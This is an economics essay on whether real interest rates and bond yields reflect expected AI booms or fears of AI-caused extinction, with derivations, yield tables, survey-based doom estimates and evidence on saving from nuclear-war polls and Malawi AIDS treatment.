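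Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of default insurance moved little around AI releases, and that corporate spreads widened only when a release was disappointing. Both results count against the idea that AI makes government debt safer. The default insurance result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a government that borrows in its own currency can avoid paying the full value of its debts without defaulting. In slides from May 2026, Lustig expects heavy borrowing to end in inflation or financial repression (policies that make banks and other institutions hold government debt at low yields). Standard default insurance would not cover losses from either.

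Corporate spreads are also hard to interpret, because AI changes the prospects of the companies that issue the bonds. If good news makes those companies safer, their yields may fall along with government yields and leave the spread unchanged.

Evidence from term premiums is also inconclusive. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO uses a Federal Reserve staff model to break down the fall in long-term yields around AI releases, and attributes about half of it to a smaller term premium. Kung and colleagues expect that result, but it would also appear if households worried about losing their jobs were buying long-term bonds as protection.

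Several of these forces could operate together, though some would weaken one another. The US government relies heavily on wage taxes. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital, as in Maresca's 2026 model, workers would want to hold more government bonds while the government lost part of the revenue it needs to repay them.

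## How much a private fear of catastrophe should add to interest rates

Fear of extinction should raise interest rates even if unequal gains, new products or healthier public finances cancel the effect of an AI boom on rates. The rise may be small, however. An investor who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years should want about seven extra percentage points a year on a ten-year loan. But if investors who share her view own only 2% of the world's wealth, the market rate may rise by about a quarter of a point.

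### Impatience and the chance of not being there

In the 1880s the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk explained interest by giving three reasons why people value present goods above future ones: they expect to be better off later; they underestimate their future wants, partly because life is short and uncertain; and they can put goods they already have into slower but more productive methods of production. In 1930 the American economist Irving Fisher reduced the theory to two forces, impatience to spend income and opportunity to invest it, and he counted the uncertainty of life among the causes of impatience. *Connecting Classical and Early Neoclassical Views on Savings and Capital Formation* finds a similar division in Ramsey's theory, between how saving becomes capital and how people balance consumption now against consumption later.

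Böhm-Bawerk and Fisher both treated the risk of death as one source of impatience among several. For the debate about AI, it helps to distinguish that risk from pure impatience. A purely impatient person prefers a pleasure this year to the same pleasure next year even if she is certain to be alive for both, while a perfectly patient person may still prefer it this year because she might die before next year.

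Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called it "ethically indefensible" for a society to discount later enjoyments, and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. Without discounting, his rule implies that a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. In some calculations he did discount, at a rate that makes an enjoyment today count twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later, or about 0.7% a year. But he assumed that no misfortune would ever sweep away a society's savings, and he named wars and earthquakes as his most serious omission.

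Ramsey was less strict about discounting in private. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes a 1925 after-dinner talk in which Ramsey told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound interest was "almost nothing". Dasgupta favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk, whereas his paper was about the rate a society ought to use. Bond prices depend on personal rates, so Ramsey's moral objection to discounting has no bearing on what those prices should be.

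People who accept the moral objection can still discount for the risk of extinction. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government rejected giving less weight to future generations just because they live later, but kept a discount rate of 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity would not survive. That rate implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction per century.

The standard way to include death in a saver's plans comes from Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. The saver multiplies the value of consumption at each future date by the probability that she will be alive to enjoy it. If she is impatient at a rate ρ and faces a constant chance of death h each year (the hazard rate), consumption t years from now receives the weight

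e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

A person's plans depend only on the sum of their impatience, ρ, and their perceived yearly chance of death, h. Someone with 2% impatience who feels safe makes the same plans as someone with 1% impatience who sees a 1% yearly chance of death, so nobody could tell them apart by how much they save.

Insurance can cancel the effect of h for an individual death. Suppose a thousand people of the same age each put $100 into a fund that earns no interest, and 2% of them die within a year. If the survivors divide the money, each gets about $102, just enough to make up for the 2% chance of not collecting. This is a fair annuity. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* also describes a "negative annuity", in which a person borrows a dollar now and repays slightly more, but only if she is still alive. People who can buy and sell such contracts at fair prices have no reason to spend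 faster because they might die, and the interest rate on ordinary loans need not rise to reflect the risk.

Extinction would leave no survivors to share an annuity fund. It would also cancel everyone's debts, so for extinction risk every ordinary loan is already a negative annuity, meaning a debt that is cancelled when the borrower dies. The interest rate itself therefore has to include the charge for that risk.

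Extinction also differs from an individual death because it would kill the heirs. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that people who expect to die next year have no reason to save unless they want to leave something behind. A parent with a fatal illness may save as much as ever for her children, but that reason to save disappears if she expects them to die too.

### How a yearly hazard enters the rate

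The saver's choice behind the Ramsey rule needs only one change. She gets her money back only if humanity survives the year, which has a probability of 1 − h, so she multiplies the value of the repayment by that probability:

c₀^(−γ) = (1 − h) × (1 + r) × c₁^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

With consumption growing at the rate g, this becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

and for small rates

r = ρ + h + γg

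Here ρ is impatience alone. If the real rate is 3% and everyone comes to believe there is a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the rate rises to 4%. Chow and colleagues write the same condition in their November 2023 paper. They define δ as the probability of death, but in their equation it works as the probability of survival.

Each percentage point of hazard h adds one point to the interest rate, whereas each point of growth adds γ points. Economists' estimates of γ differ by a factor of ten, but this doesn't change how much h adds. Chow and colleagues report that the effect of extinction risk is also the same in models that separate people's dislike of risk from their wish for steady consumption.

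The derivation holds consumption growth fixed for simplicity, but fear of extinction could lower it. In Fisher's terms, this fear makes people more impatient without changing their opportunities to invest. Suppose firms could always earn 5% on new factories, however many they built. The real rate would then stay at 5% whatever people feared. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a 2% hazard would lower consumption growth from 4% to 2%, because people would run down the capital stock or add to it more slowly. In practice, the remaining factories earn more as capital becomes scarcer, so the increase in the interest rate would approach the full 2 percentage points, perhaps over many years. Fear of extinction might therefore lead to low investment as well as high rates.

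### The most that a given probability can add

Published estimates of catastrophe usually give a probability by some date instead of a yearly hazard. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the chance that humanity survives to a given date as e raised to minus the hazard accumulated by then. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is thus equivalent to a constant hazard of 1.05% a year. If that hazard continued for ever, humanity could expect to last about 95 years.

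A bond gives the same result directly. Suppose a bond will make a single payment of one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in T years, and that its yield would be r₀ if nobody feared a catastrophe. With continuous compounding its price is e^(−r₀T). Now suppose investors see a probability q that an event before year T will make money worthless to them. The payment is useful only in the remaining cases, so the price falls to (1 − q) × e^(−r₀T), and the yield becomes

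r₀ − ln(1 − q)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. A ten-year bond with an underlying yield of 2% would cost 81.9 cents. A 20% chance that money will become worthless lowers the price to 65.5 cents and raises the yield to 4.2%.

| Chance that the event comes before the bond matures | Addition to a ten-year yield, in percentage points | Addition to a thirty-year yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
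| 5% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

No event with the same probability can add more than this, because money cannot have negative value to its owner. If an extra dollar is worth v times its usual value after the event, the formula uses q × (1 − v) instead of q. In a disaster that people survive, v can be greater than one, which lowers the yield, as in Barro's model.

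Extreme abundance lies between these cases. If people become ten times richer than they would otherwise have been, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them when γ is 1. A 20% chance of this happening by the time a ten-year bond matures adds 2.0 percentage points to its yield, compared with 2.2 for a 20% chance of extinction. With γ at 0.5, it adds 1.5 points. A higher γ or greater wealth brings the figure closer to 2.2 but never above it. Likewise, a 10% chance of extinction combined with a 10% chance of boundless wealth adds no more than a 20% chance of extinction does.

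The effect on yields depends on when the danger comes as well as how probable it is. If all of a 20% risk falls within the next ten years, it adds 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year yield but only 0.74 to the thirty-year yield. Lenders who expected one dangerous decade followed by safety would therefore raise ten-year yields by about 1.5 points relative to thirty-year yields. Dangers that come after a bond matures do not affect its yield. David Beckworth, the host of the Mercatus Center interview, asked Halperin whether the eventual cold death of the universe should make interest rates very high, and Halperin said it would only for loans that lasted until then.

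Uncertainty about the hazard itself also reduces the effect on long loans. A known, constant hazard produces a constant discount rate, but *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that an uncertain hazard produces a rate that falls as the delay grows. Imagine an investor who thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 10% yearly chance of extinction or none. She would want an extra 4.9 percentage points of interest on a one-year loan, 3.8 on a ten-year loan and 2.1 on a thirty-year loan. If humanity survives for thirty years, AI probably carried no extinction risk, so her average hazard over a long period is lower than her estimate of about 5% for next year.

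### What actual yields leave room for

The formula can also convert a yield into the largest probability consistent with it. Halperin quoted a thirty-year real rate of 2.75% in March 2026. If the rate would otherwise have been 2%, the extra 0.75 points would correspond to a 20% chance that money becomes worthless within thirty years. If it would otherwise have been 1%, the chance would be about 41%. The ten-year inflation-linked yield was 2.89% in November 2026, which implies a chance of at most 9% within ten years under the first assumption and 17% under the second.

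These illustrations are weak evidence of what investors actually believe, because nobody can observe what the rate would have been without any fear or hope of AI. If it would have been 2.75%, neither fear nor hope explains any of the yield. Any probability that does fit the yield has to cover abundance as well as extinction, and investors may instead want a high yield because of inflation or government borrowing.

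But the exercise can still rule out some estimates of how much risk investors see. If all investors saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, fear alone would add 6.9 percentage points to the ten-year yield, and everything else would have to contribute about −4 points, which is hard to believe. If they all saw a 10% chance, everything else would contribute about 1.8 points, which is ordinary. Low rates are therefore good evidence that few investors expect extinction soon, but many could still take the risk seriously.

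The evidence against such a fear was stronger a few years ago, when real rates were lower. Chow and colleagues noted in their January 2023 essay that the American ten-year real rate was below −1% in March 2022. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would then have required an underlying rate below −2%. By the end of that year the real rate had reached 1.6%, and the same fear would have implied an underlying rate of about 0.5%. This rise of more than 2.5 points in nine months made the yield compatible with a greater private fear of catastrophe, and it could have happened without any change in opinions about AI.

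### What researchers and forecasters say

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned with a warning that the people building AI think it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Asked about the figure on the BBC, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

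Optimists answer that people, companies and governments usually fix dangerous problems as they emerge. They also argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the worst attempts to cause harm easier to stop. The L.A. Times adds the more cynical view that big AI companies talk about danger because they want regulation that keeps out smaller competitors. An investor would have to judge these arguments before deciding how much extra yield to demand, and she can learn little about them from bond prices.

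People who regularly make forecasts tend to give much lower probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts this chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of that due to AI.

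The table shows the most that each estimate could add to the yield on a bond that matures at the end of the period, if every investor shared the estimate and expected to have no use for money after the catastrophe.

| Estimate | Event | Probability | Largest addition to the yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction from AI within ten years | Above 10% | 1.05 at a probability of exactly 10% |
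| Median expert, rapid AI progress | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2050 | 5% | 0.21 |
| Median expert, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2050 | 1% | 0.04 |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% | 0.04 |

Except for Hubinger's, these additions are too small to detect in a bond yield, which can move by 0.04 points in an afternoon. The experts' figures probably overstate the effect, because most people would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and fear of such a disaster can lower interest rates on safe assets.

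Metaculus users also have an incentive to predict survival. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that forecasters can do this safely, because their scores will not matter if everybody dies. A trader who bets against extinction is protected in the same way, so the forecasts are not a fully independent check on the market.

Many famous estimates can't be converted into yields because they have no date. Growiec and Prettner reproduce a list that runs from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 50% for Hinton. Hinton may not have changed his mind by September, since a 10% chance within ten years is compatible with a 50% chance over a longer period.

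Even with a date, a probability of doom is not enough to predict interest rates, because the effect also depends on what happens if doom is avoided. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it then takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and, if they do not, that it later goes wrong and cannot correct itself (p₄):

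p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four chances are 50%, the probability of doom is 19%, and the probability of an AI-run economy that grows explosively and benefits people is 6%. Suppose instead that AI is certain to arrive and the other chances are 30%, 30% and 50%. The probability of doom barely changes, at 20%, but the probability of the beneficial AI-run economy rises to about 10%, and the probability of faster growth with humans still in charge rises from 25% to 70%. Two investors with nearly the same fear of AI could therefore want quite different interest rates.

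Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on who is surveyed. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. People who attended the event, a talk on existential risk at Harvard, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, but people who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical.

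Bond yields need not reflect the median view. A few people with extreme views can move an average a long way, especially if they have money. If the researchers had been asked only about extinction in the next thirty years and had given the same answers, the median answer would justify adding 0.17 percentage points to a thirty-year yield, and the mean answer 0.59.

### From one investor's fear to the market rate

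Chow and colleagues weight people by wealth in their reply about inequality, and the same weighting applies to fears of catastrophe. When γ is 1, the hazard included in the market interest rate is roughly the average of people's private estimates of it, weighted by wealth.

Suppose investors who own 2% of the world's wealth see a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, which is a hazard of 6.9% a year. Everybody else sees a hazard of 0.1% a year, the figure from Stern's review. The average is

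0.02 × 6.9% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.24%

The market rate rises by about 0.24 percentage points, and the minority who fear catastrophe account for only 0.14 points of that. Each of them would still want an extra 6.9 points of interest to lend for ten years. To raise the market rate by a full point on their own, people with this fear would need to own about 14% of all wealth.

Weighting by wealth is an approximation, and it can understate the influence of frightened people because they spend a larger share of their wealth each year. In the simplest model, where total output is fixed in advance, the correct weights are shares of spending. If a person with γ = 1 expects the hazard to last, she spends a fraction ρ + h of her wealth each year. With ρ at 1%, the frightened minority spends 7.9% of its wealth and everyone else spends 1.1%. The minority owns 2% of the wealth but does about 13% of the spending,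 and the ten-year yield rises by about 0.75 percentage points.

That figure assumes the minority expects the danger to last forever. If they expect it to pass after ten years, they have good reason to keep most of their savings for the safe period that may follow. They then spend about 1.9% of their wealth a year, and the ten-year yield rises by only 0.27 percentage points, close to the crude estimate. The rise would be even smaller if firms could respond by investing less.

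In this example, a private fear may add between a twenty-fifth and a ninth of its full effect to the market rate. Even the larger effect would be hard to notice. Believers in a coming catastrophe can therefore answer the argument from low rates by saying that they are too few and not rich enough to raise rates noticeably. They can say this without thinking the market irrational, and whether or not a bet against bonds could pay off in time. But they must believe that people who have misjudged the danger own nearly all of the world's wealth.

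### How the patient come to own the capital

Frightened people who spend more also become poorer relative to everyone else. In the model with γ at 1, a person's wealth grows each year at the interest rate minus both ρ and her private hazard. If the minority in the example stayed afraid and humanity survived, its share of the world's wealth would fall from 2% to about 1% after ten years and to less than 0.3% after thirty. The market rate would fall back as the minority lost influence, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

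Ramsey foresaw this result in 1928. Attanasio notes in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that the third section of Ramsey's paper discusses how interest rates form in the short and the long run. There Ramsey considers people who discount the future at different rates. Those whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep accumulating wealth, while those whose rate is above it run theirs down. Eventually the most patient people own all the capital, the interest rate equals their discount rate, and everyone else lives at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that cannot borrow against their future wages. In his model the less patient households own nothing and live on their wages.

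A private fear of extinction has the same effect as impatience in this process, so over time capital passes to people who are not afraid. People with mistaken beliefs also lose money in ordinary markets, which is one reason to trust prices. An investor who constantly overestimates the risk that companies will default sells their bonds too cheaply and loses money to investors who judge the risk better. But someone who fears extinction loses wealth relative to others every year that humanity survives, whether the true risk was one in a million or one in twenty. If extinction happens, no market is left in which she could profit from having been right. So while humanity survives, prices move towards the views of people who think extinction is unlikely, even if those people are wrong.

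A fear of extinction gives a person a reason to move some spending forward, because money spent this year benefits her whether or not humanity survives, while savings are useful only if it does. One could argue that she should plan as if humanity will survive and save as much as ever, since her savings make no difference otherwise. But that argument overlooks what she would gain by spending the money before an extinction. Whether real people move spending forward for this reason is an empirical question.

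The selection is also slow. In the example, the minority's share of wealth takes ten years to halve, even with a fear far greater than Hubinger's, and one good or bad year in the stock market can change that share as much. A researcher who fears AI may also hold shares in the company that builds it. If those shares rise much faster than other assets, she can spend freely and still own a growing share of the world's wealth. The people most afraid of AI could gain influence over interest rates for as long as AI companies prospered.

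## Whether people save less when they expect to die

In the simple model, a person who comes to fear extinction spends more and saves less. An investor who fears that a government will default can sell its bonds and buy shares, but switching assets would not help against extinction, which would make them all worthless. Fear of extinction can therefore move interest rates only if people save less in total or borrow more, so the argument depends on whether real people do this.

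Chow and colleagues looked for studies of how extinction risk affects real interest rates and found essentially none. The closest studies are of people who feared nuclear war and people who expected to die early.

### Fear of nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least 50% likely. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to test whether this fear affected saving. The more likely people thought nuclear war was, the less likely they were to be adding to their savings rather than running them down. People who were more fearful also tended to report less favourable changes in their saving and to plan to save less relative to their current saving. These links remained statistically significant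 after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

Chow and colleagues report a sample of 431 people. Their January essay correctly linked fear of nuclear war to lower saving, but their November 2023 paper mistakenly links it to higher saving.

The economist Joel Slemrod had already looked for the same pattern in national statistics. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he argued that a greater threat of nuclear war shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to postpone consumption. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for American saving since the Second World War. In a 1990 study, he compared 19 developed countries and found tentative signs that people saved less where fear of nuclear war was greater. Russett and Slemrod considered their survey results broadly consistent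 with this earlier work.

The comparisons between countries and over time are weak evidence. The nineteen countries differ in their taxes, pensions and age structures, and any of these could affect saving more than fear of war does. The survey is better evidence because it compares people in the same economy, but fearful people may still differ from others in ways it didn't measure.

Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction, because many people might survive it. By Barro's reasoning, people who expect to survive a disaster should save more to prepare for it. The Americans who feared nuclear war saved less, so they may have expected to die or to lose their savings in the war. Either belief would make lenders want a higher interest rate.

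### AIDS treatment in Malawi

The best evidence that expecting to live longer makes people save more comes from Malawi, where AIDS had sharply reduced life expectancy. The government began providing free antiretroviral treatment at nine clinics in June 2004 and had extended it to nearly 300 by the end of 2010. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler used when and where treatment became available to separate its effect from other changes.

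Baranov and Kohler followed the same rural adults through surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Treatment reached the area shortly before the 2008 survey, and the median distance to a clinic that offered it fell from 27 kilometres to about 9. Even a few kilometres made regular visits difficult for someone without a car or a bus service. They therefore compared how saving changed among people living at different distances from the clinics. Before treatment arrived, the trend in saving had not differed by distance.

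Living about three kilometres from HIV treatment instead of nine raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points. It also added 0.3 years to children's schooling and raised spending on their education by about $2.50, in a population whose labour income averaged $81 a year. The effects were similar among people without HIV, so the medicine's direct effect on patients' health cannot explain them.

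A better explanation is that respondents expected to live longer. Before treatment arrived, they put their chance of dying within five years at 39% on average, while life tables implied about 10% for people in their late thirties. Having a clinic six kilometres closer raised their expected lifespan by about six years. Higher income is an unlikely cause because reported earnings did not rise, but Baranov and Kohler could not rule out that better mental health contributed.

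They estimate that each extra year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points, a much weaker response than the simple model predicts. Consider a woman who expects to live another 40 years, earns $50,000 a year and has $1 million of wealth, including future earnings. If she comes to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction every decade, her expected remaining lifespan falls by about seven years. With γ = 1 and a time preference of 1%, the model predicts that she will spend roughly $6,300 more a year. The estimate from Malawi implies an increase of only about $700.

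The comparison is rough because very poor farmers may respond differently from people who own bonds, and because the survey counted only cash and money in bank accounts and savings groups. It left out land, housing and large animals, which were much more important forms of wealth. But if wealthy savers responded as weakly as these villagers, widespread fear of extinction would raise interest rates by much less than the yearly risk of extinction.

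### Learning that other people live longer

Chow and colleagues also cite an experiment in Malawi as evidence that higher life expectancy directly causes more saving. The experiment cannot show this, because the participants did not come to expect longer lives for themselves.

*Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which began in 2017 with adults aged 45 and over. Like the younger adults, people in this age group were far too pessimistic. In surveys between 2006 and 2018, they put their chance of surviving five years at 46% to 58%, whereas life tables implied 83% to 87%. In randomly selected villages, the researchers showed participants three videos explaining why Malawians were living longer, then pictures illustrating the survival chances of people their age and sex.

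A year later, participants in those villages rated the five-year survival chances of a healthy person like themselves about 4 percentage points higher than participants elsewhere did. They rated their own chances only 0.4 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ciancio and colleagues suggest that people thought they already knew enough about their own health, or believed that God would decide when they died.

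In an earlier version of the study, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) reported that participants who saw the videos also invested more in tools, seeds, fertiliser and small livestock. They conjectured that these people expected others in their households to live longer and so benefit from the investments for more years. If so, the experiment supports the argument about extinction in a different way than Chow and colleagues intended. People who invest because their families will outlive them should invest less if they expect their families to die too.

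The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about opinion polls. Participants accepted new information about people in general without applying it to themselves. Someone might likewise tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity, yet keep contributing the same amount to her pension.

### Schooling and beliefs about survival

Some other evidence concerns education, an investment that pays off only over a long working life. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, reduces life expectancy to around 60 years. According to Chow and colleagues, a 2013 study by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that people who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues also cite research on Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953 and each additional year of life expectancy increased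 years of education by 3%. In Malawi, Baranov and Kohler used the difference between boys' and girls' gains in life expectancy to estimate that an extra year of life expectancy adds 0.1 years of schooling.

These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to have less time to benefit. They are weaker evidence about saving, because people can leave money to their families but not a degree. A student who learns that she carries the Huntington's mutation might leave college but save more for her children.

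Chow and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle found, in American survey data, that people who were more pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income. This held after the researchers accounted for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic differences. The study compares different people at one time, so it cannot establish that pessimism caused the lower saving. For example, poor health might make people expect to die sooner and also leave them with medical bills.

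### Dying alone and dying together

A parent's own risk of death can reduce her saving much less than an equal risk of extinction would, because her children could still use the money if only she died. Suppose a mother has a 2% chance of dying this year and values a dollar left to her children 80% as much as a dollar she could spend herself. Her death would destroy only a fifth of the value of her savings, so the risk reduces her willingness to save by as much as a 0.4% chance of losing them completely. A 2% chance of extinction would have five times the effect, because her savings would lose all their value.

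Studies of people who face only their own death may therefore understate how much people would cut their saving if they feared extinction. AIDS treatment is a closer parallel than Huntington's testing, because it improved the chances of survival for whole communities, including the respondents' children.

Debt makes the difference larger. A dead person's debts reduce what her heirs receive, whereas extinction would leave neither heirs nor creditors.

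Other differences between individual death and extinction make the effect on saving harder to predict. In economic theory, people who expect longer lives could save more to pay for a longer old age, or less because they expect more healthy working years. In Malawi, fear of AIDS could also make people save for medical care and funerals. A sudden extinction would involve no such expenses, and it could kill young workers as easily as pensioners.

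The danger was also much easier to see in Malawi. The typical respondent knew two people who were sick with AIDS and two others who had died of it in the past year, and went to three funerals a month. People haven't seen AI kill those around them, so they may react less to an abstract argument about extinction, even if they consider it sound.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that interest rates across an economy don't necessarily rise when individuals save less. If one village in Malawi saves less, lenders elsewhere can easily make up the difference. If people around the world shared the same fear, fewer would be willing to do so, but the fear would raise rates only if it were common among people with substantial wealth.

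### Planning for the futures in which people survive

One critic of the 2023 essay argued that even someone who feared extinction should not save less, because people should plan only for the futures in which humanity survives. The reasoning is the same as in the card players' saying "play to your outs", where outs are the cards that could still rescue a losing hand. A player who will lose unless she draws an ace should play as though she will draw it, because nothing she does will matter otherwise.

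But only the final result counts in a card game, whereas people enjoy their spending along the way. Suppose a woman has wealth W to divide between spending now, c₀, and spending later, c₁. She sees a probability q that humanity will die out in between. With γ = 1 and no interest or time preference, she should choose the amounts that make the following as large as possible:

ln c₀ + (1 − q) × ln c₁

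The best choice is c₀ = W ÷ (2 − q). She spends half her wealth now if she sees no danger, and two-thirds if she sees a 50% chance of extinction. The factor (1 − q) already means she values later spending only in futures where she survives. The critic's rule would also have her ignore the futures that end in extinction when deciding how much to spend now, even though she would still be alive to enjoy that spending.

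The rule works much better when the end is too close for extra money to bring much pleasure. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of ending tomorrow, and someone offers a homeowner $1 million today for her $1.5 million house, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. If the world survives, she loses $500,000. She should accept only if one day of luxury is worth that risk, and for most people it would not be.

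Even over several years, the benefit of spending early may be too small for people to bother. For example, a household might have $5 million to spend over 50 years, including future earnings, and normally spend $100,000 a year. If it comes to believe there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years, then with γ = 1 and no interest or time preference, its best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. But the household would benefit just as much from keeping its old plan and spending 3% more each year. High interest on a loan or a strong dislike of cutting back later could easily wipe out that gain.

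The results from Malawi and the Cold War surveys count against the idea that people ignore the futures in which they die, but they do not rule out a weak response. If most households that feared extinction kept saving and spending as before, yields would barely rise, even though each household would be making only a small mistake. Professional investors could not easily correct this. A pension fund has to invest whatever its members pay in, and a trader who bets on higher yields profits only if other people eventually save less or borrow more.

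The effect of an expected AI boom on interest rates depends less on household saving than the effect of expected extinction does, because firms would borrow more in a boom even if households saved as much as before. If households are slow to change how much they save, interest rates could therefore reflect a widespread fear of extinction less than they would reflect widespread hopes of a boom.

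## How early markets priced other unprecedented events

Even if people save less when they fear extinction, bond yields can warn of AI only if investors expect it before it arrives. Chow and colleagues think investors would, and their January 2023 essay cites two occasions when share prices seemed to reflect facts that the public did not know. Readers replied with examples of investors being slow or wrong. Past cases suggest that investors can price an upheaval months or even years ahead if insiders already know of it or if something similar has happened recently. In other cases, prices barely moved until the event was under way.

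### What early pricing would look like

Prices move when investors' beliefs change, which may be long before the event. If markets price in an event early, prices therefore move much more beforehand than on the day. For example, if investors became convinced tomorrow that transformative AI would arrive in 2040, long-term yields would jump tomorrow and might not move unusually in 2040.

Bond yields could also show when investors expected the event, through forward rates. A forward rate is the interest rate investors can fix today for a loan that starts in a later year, and it can be calculated from ordinary yields. Suppose a ten-year bond yields 2% a year and a fifteen-year bond yields 3%. Ignoring compounding, the ten-year bond earns 20% over its life and the fifteen-year bond earns 45%. The extra five years therefore earn 25%, which is a forward rate of 5% a year.

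Now suppose that real yields are 2% at every maturity, and investors come to see a 40% chance that money will lose its value between years 10 and 15, through either extinction or extreme abundance. They expect no danger before or after that. The formula for a private fear of catastrophe then gives these rates:

| Maturity of the bond | Yield | Forward rate for the years since the previous maturity |
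|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 years | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| 20 years | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 30 years | 3.7% | 2.0% |

The thirty-year yield rises by only 1.7 percentage points, which inflation or government borrowing could also explain. But forward rates for the dangerous years rise by about 10 points while rates for the years before and after stay the same, and few ordinary causes would produce that pattern. The yield curve, which is the set of yields at all maturities, could therefore show when investors expect the event.

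The bulge would move closer over time. Five years later, the danger would be 5 to 10 years away, and a new ten-year bond would yield 7.1%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The ten-year yield can therefore rise without any news.

The method works only if investors roughly agree on a date. If they spread the same 40% chance evenly over thirty years, every forward rate rises by 1.7 points, so there is no bulge. Forward rates also magnify small errors in yields, and a mistake of 0.1 points in the fifteen-year yield shifts the forward rate in this example by 0.3 points.

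### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research institute, wanted to know which metal fuelled the new American hydrogen bomb. His colleagues could not tell him because the answer was secret, so he compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium and thorium. Lithium Corporation of America stood out, and he circulated a memorandum naming lithium. RAND soon made him withdraw it.

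Chow and colleagues write that lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the announcement of the 1954 bomb tests, while other producers' shares stayed flat, even though nothing about lithium's role was public. The prices in Newhard's *The stock market speaks* (2014) do not fit this account.

| Date | Lithium Corporation's share price |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 |
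| 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the test | $8.875 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

The 461% is the gain for the whole of 1954, including the two months before the test on 1 March. After the test, the shares gained 224%. Shares in the three other producers in the comparison gained between 61% and 64% over the year, while the Dow Jones index of large American companies gained 43%. Lithium's role was also partly public before the test. On 28 January 1954, the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new hydrogen bomb and named Lithium Corporation as one of three producers.

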